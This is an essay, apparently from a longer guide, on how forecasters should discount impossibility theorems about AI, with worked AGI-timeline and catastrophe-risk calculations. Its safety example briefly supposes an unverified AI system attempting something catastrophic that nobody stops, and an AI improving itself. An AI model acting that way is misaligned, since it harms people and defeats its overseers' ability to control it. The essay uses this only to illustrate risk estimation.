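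Papers about AI seem to be less reliable. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues ran an automatic checker on 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. It flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24 to 36 percent of them, depending on the venue. Human reviewers checked a sample of the flags and confirmed 83 percent as real mistakes. The flags cover errors in tables and text as well as proofs, so they don't measure the share of theorems that are false. But they are a good reason not to treat a new theorem as certain just because it has passed peer review.

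If Lean accepts a proof, there is little reason to doubt its individual steps. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released AI-written Lean versions of 27,939 papers, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI*. Some of these proofs assume well-known results that nobody has yet formalized. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* also warns that people still need to verify that each formal statement matches the one in the paper. Lean also can't check whether a theorem's assumptions hold in the real world.

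The forecaster should also list any conjectures the theorem needs, such as the exponential-time hypothesis, which is still unproven, because the argument loses its support if one of them turns out to be false.

### What else would it rule out?

An argument that rules out something that already exists must contain a mistake. Guerzhoy's ImageNet substitution showed that the AGI proof has this flaw, and Yao's paradox about safety would also imply that models can't learn to write grammatical English. Checking for this is quick and often requires no mathematics, so it makes sense to do it before studying the proof.

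Other arguments describe real limits that also apply to people. In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) presents incompleteness and chaos as two independent limits on algorithmic agents, but neither is a reason to think AI will remain less capable than people.

How much a limit on both humans and AI matters depends on the question. A limit on everyone's weather forecasts is almost irrelevant to whether AI will outperform human meteorologists, but it is very strong evidence that no one will accurately predict the weather in London on a particular day six months from now.

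### How cheaply can developers change the problem?

The forecaster should try changing each of the theorem's five parts and ask how much usefulness the change would lose or how much extra computation it would need. Allowing a halting checker to answer "unknown" makes it only slightly less useful if it rarely does so. Letting a transformer write out its reasoning takes more tokens and time, and voting on each move in the Towers of Hanoi took about three times as many model calls.

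Other changes are impractical or aren't available yet. The workaround for Lynch's messaging problem keeps slowing the network down, so a forecaster could reasonably treat it as no workaround. In 1969, nobody had a good way to train hidden units. Forecasters should give a theorem much less weight if they can name a workaround that developers already use than if they can only hope somebody will invent one.

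### Capability, date or risk

The last question is what the theorem is supposed to show. The table lists the main kinds of theorem and the conclusions each does and doesn't support.

| Kind of theorem | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | No single method is right about every case | Failure on the cases people care about |
| Worst-case hardness | No fast method works on every instance, if the conjecture holds | Poor results on typical instances |
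| Limit on one architecture | That design fails once the task is large enough | Failure of other designs, or of the same design with tools |
| Learning from any possible source | Every learner needs assumptions that fit its data | No learner can suit the real world |
| Hallucination by diagonal argument | Each model gets some possible set of truths wrong | A rate of errors in use |
| Training in a closed loop | Models lose information if they learn only from their own output | Decline when developers keep old data or check answers |
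| Chaos | Detailed predictions fail beyond some horizon | Inability to steer events with frequent corrections |
| No universal safety test | Nobody can sort all programs into safe and unsafe without error | A probability of catastrophe |

None of these theorems supports a date without further assumptions about how fast the relevant technology will change.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

An impossibility argument seems to give a probability of zero, but that is only the probability if the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the chance that it isn't. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

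P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Here P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is flawed, the formula gives just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the second term.

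Ord and colleagues were writing about particle colliders. One influential safety paper estimated the risk from a collider at less than two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk. Two researchers did find a flaw in the argument, after the collider had been running for five years. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. The estimated risk was still tiny after the flaw was corrected.

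For a claim that AI can't do something, P(X | A) is zero and only the second term remains. But P(X | not A) is usually much larger than in the collider case, because it is the probability the forecaster would have given X without the theorem. If she would otherwise give a capability a 40 percent chance, and she is 90 percent sure of an argument against it, her final estimate should be 4 percent.

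The formula also applies to arguments for near-certainty. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and notes that most of the remaining doubt should come from the chance that the model is wrong. Someone who hears that catastrophe is mathematically certain should make the same correction. If she gives that argument a 30 percent chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 5 percent if it were unsound, her estimate should be about 34 percent.

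Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in its theory, model or calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed in its theory, because physicists didn't yet know that radioactive decay produces heat. For a limit theorem, the proof is the calculation, and the bridging premise is part of the model. These failures aren't always independent, so a forecaster should estimate the probability of each one assuming that the earlier parts of the argument hold.

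Several arguments for the same conclusion are stronger than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose two arguments each rely on a bridging premise with a 10 percent chance of being true. If the premises are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 19 percent. If both arguments rely on the same premise, the chance is still 10 percent. Arguments from Gödel's, Turing's and Rice's theorems often share the premise that useful work requires a method that never fails, so citing all three adds little to citing one.

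### A timeline example

All the inputs in this example are illustrative, although the starting forecast comes from a real survey. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this an 80 percent chance before 2100. Conditional on that happening, the median forecasts were a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying these by 80 percent gives overall chances of 20, 40 and 60 percent.

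Now suppose that someone presents a theorem as a reason why AI of the current kind can't reach AGI. The forecaster needs three numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the proof is right, which she puts at 95 percent;
- *b*, the chance that the bridging premise holds if the proof is right;
- *w*, the chance that nobody has found an affordable workaround by a given date, if the limit is real.

She assumes that *w* halves every 13 years from 2026. If the limit is real, AGI arrives on the date it would have arrived anyway or the date of the workaround, whichever is later. Treating those two dates as independent, her new estimate for any year is

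prior × (1 − *p* × *b* × *w*).

With a strong bridging premise, *b* might be 80 percent, and with a weak one, 10 percent. In the strong case, the chance that the theorem still blocks AGI in 2039 is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.38, so her estimate for that year falls from 20 percent to 20 × 0.62, or about 12 percent.

| AGI by | Prior | No workaround yet (*w*) | With a weak premise | With a strong premise |
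|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 50% | 19% | 12% |
| 2050 | 40% | 28% | 39% | 32% |
| 2065 | 60% | 13% | 59% | 54% |
| 2100 | 80% | 2% | 80% | 79% |

If we draw straight lines between these points, the prior probability of AGI passes 50% in about 2057. The weak premise delays that date by less than a year, and the strong one by nearly five years.

Being more certain of the proof would make little difference. Even if Lean had checked every step and *p* were 100 percent, the strong-premise estimate for 2039 would fall only from 12.4 to 12 percent. Workarounds matter far more. If *w* took 50 years to halve instead of 13, the strong premise would delay the date by about 30 years, to the late 2080s, while the weak premise would still delay it by only about two years.

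The definition of AGI can matter more than any of this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires success on 90 percent of tasks, so a theorem about perfect performance is only weakly relevant to it.

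The prior may also underestimate the pace of progress. The same experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success. Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours by early May, before the survey closed. Todd likewise found that AI experts had underestimated recent progress. A forecaster who has a better starting estimate should use it and apply the same adjustment.

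### Counting a limit twice

This calculation assumes that the prior doesn't already reflect the theorem. That is doubtful when the prior comes from an expert survey, since some of the experts may have already lowered their estimates because of the theorem. Applying the full adjustment to their forecasts would then count the theorem twice.

The mistake is clearer when the forecast starts from measured performance. Suppose a forecaster starts from the 46 percent of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed in October 2026, reads that language models inevitably make errors, guesses that these errors will spoil a tenth of the agents' work, and lowers the figure to 41 percent. The agents were already making those errors when OpenAI measured them, so the right figure is still 46 percent. Extrapolating a trend in such measurements also accounts for the errors, as long as their effect keeps changing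 in the same way.

A limit deserves a separate adjustment when it will become more severe outside the range of the data, as with the theorem about single-vector search. With the typical margin that Weller and colleagues assume, a system needs at least 233 numbers per document to be able to return any set of 100 documents out of 10,000, and at least 425 to do the same for a million. A company whose system uses 300 numbers per document might see no sign of this limit when testing on 10,000 documents, then run into it as the collection grows.

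### A safety example

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period. Again, all the numbers are illustrative. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that developers will deploy powerful systems they can't verify, a 25 percent chance that one of those systems will then attempt something catastrophic, and a 50 percent chance that nobody will stop it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 10 percent. She also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that someone will build a reliable certification tool in time, which would reduce the risk to 1 percent. Her overall estimate is therefore

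0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%.

She then learns about Rice's theorem. The proof is as secure as any in mathematics, so the only doubt is about the bridging premise that a useful tool would have to give a correct verdict on every possible program. If she gives that premise a 10 percent chance of being true, the chance of getting a tool falls from 20 to 18 percent and her estimate of the risk rises to 8.4 percent. If she gives it a 90 percent chance, the chance of getting a tool falls to 2 percent and the risk rises to 9.8 percent. The 10 percent figure is more reasonable, because a useful tool can decline the hard cases.

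The theorem can't raise her estimate above 10 percent, however strong the premise, because 10 percent is already the risk without a tool. Better monitoring could have a much larger effect. If it halved the chance that nobody stops a dangerous system, the risk without a tool would fall from 10 percent to 5.

The self-certification result in *The Relativity of AGI* should lower a forecaster's estimate of AI risk only to the extent that she was worried about an AI that would wait for a certificate before improving itself.

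### Would these rules dismiss any theorem?

A critic could object that these rules would let people ignore any limit they dislike, because someone can always question a bridging premise or imagine a workaround. To test this objection, suppose an inventor offers a perpetual motion machine, a wheel that will turn forever and power a lamp without fuel.

The case against the wheel rests on the conservation of energy, a law that people have tested in a great many machines and experiments. The law doesn't rule out any machine that exists. Relaxing the standard doesn't help the inventor, because a wheel with very little friction may turn for a long time but will slow down if it has to power a lamp. She could change the system by adding a solar panel, but then the wheel would have an outside source of energy. The limit also applies to everyone, but that doesn't help her, because she claims to have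 built something that nobody can build.

The arithmetic leads to the same conclusion. If there is a one in a million chance that the law fails for ordinary machines, and a one in 1,000 chance that this particular wheel would exploit the failure, the chance that it works is one in a billion. The rules reduce the weight of many arguments about AI because those arguments have weak bridging premises or easy workarounds, but they don't reduce the weight of a limit that has neither.

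A forecaster could still cheat by choosing a low *b* whenever a theorem is inconvenient. The best protection is to write down the value and the reason for it before calculating its effect on the forecast. "Developers already sell systems that avoid this limit" is a reason that other people can check. "Somebody will think of something" is much weaker, especially if people have been looking for a workaround for decades.

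### Can benchmarks count against a proof?

Another objection, which Landgrebe and Smith raise against their critics, is that benchmark scores are poor evidence against an impossibility argument. No test score can refute a valid proof, and benchmarks do have problems. Sarma and colleagues report that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of a benchmark's release, and that test questions leak into training data.

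The forecaster's main doubt is usually about the bridging premise, which is a claim about the world. If the premise implies that AI will do badly on some kind of task, success on that task is evidence against the premise. The less likely that success would have been if the premise were true, the more it should count.

Suppose a forecaster gives a premise an 80 percent chance of being true, and a model then gets a high score on a test whose answers may have leaked. If she thinks this would happen 50 percent of the time if the premise were true and 60 percent if it were false, her confidence should fall only to 77 percent. Suppose instead that the model solves new problems whose answers nobody knew. If she thinks this would happen 10 percent of the time if the premise were true and 60 percent if it were false, her confidence should fall from 80 to 40 percent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis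 was evidence of the second kind against the premise that undecidability measures how hard mathematicians' questions are.

### When to take a limit more seriously

Failures count in a theorem's favor when they follow the pattern it predicts and remain after developers try to remove them. The gap between single-vector and multi-vector search on the shopping test followed the predicted pattern and remained after retraining.

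Repeated failure to find a workaround is also evidence that one is hard to find. Suppose a forecaster thinks *w*, the chance that nobody has found one, is equally likely to halve every 5 years or every 50. If ten years of serious effort produce nothing, she should put the chance of the slower rate at about 78 percent. The effort has to be serious, though. Few people were trying to train multilayer networks in the 1970s, so their lack of success was weaker evidence of the problem's difficulty than it seemed.

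It helps to decide in advance which events would change a forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend tying revisions to observable events. For example, they say an AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own should make people reconsider long timelines. A forecaster can also choose an event that would lengthen her timelines. She might decide to double her estimate of *b* if the next two generations of models still fail on new questions of the kind the theorem covers, even after their developers train them specifically to answer such questions and give them the usual tools.
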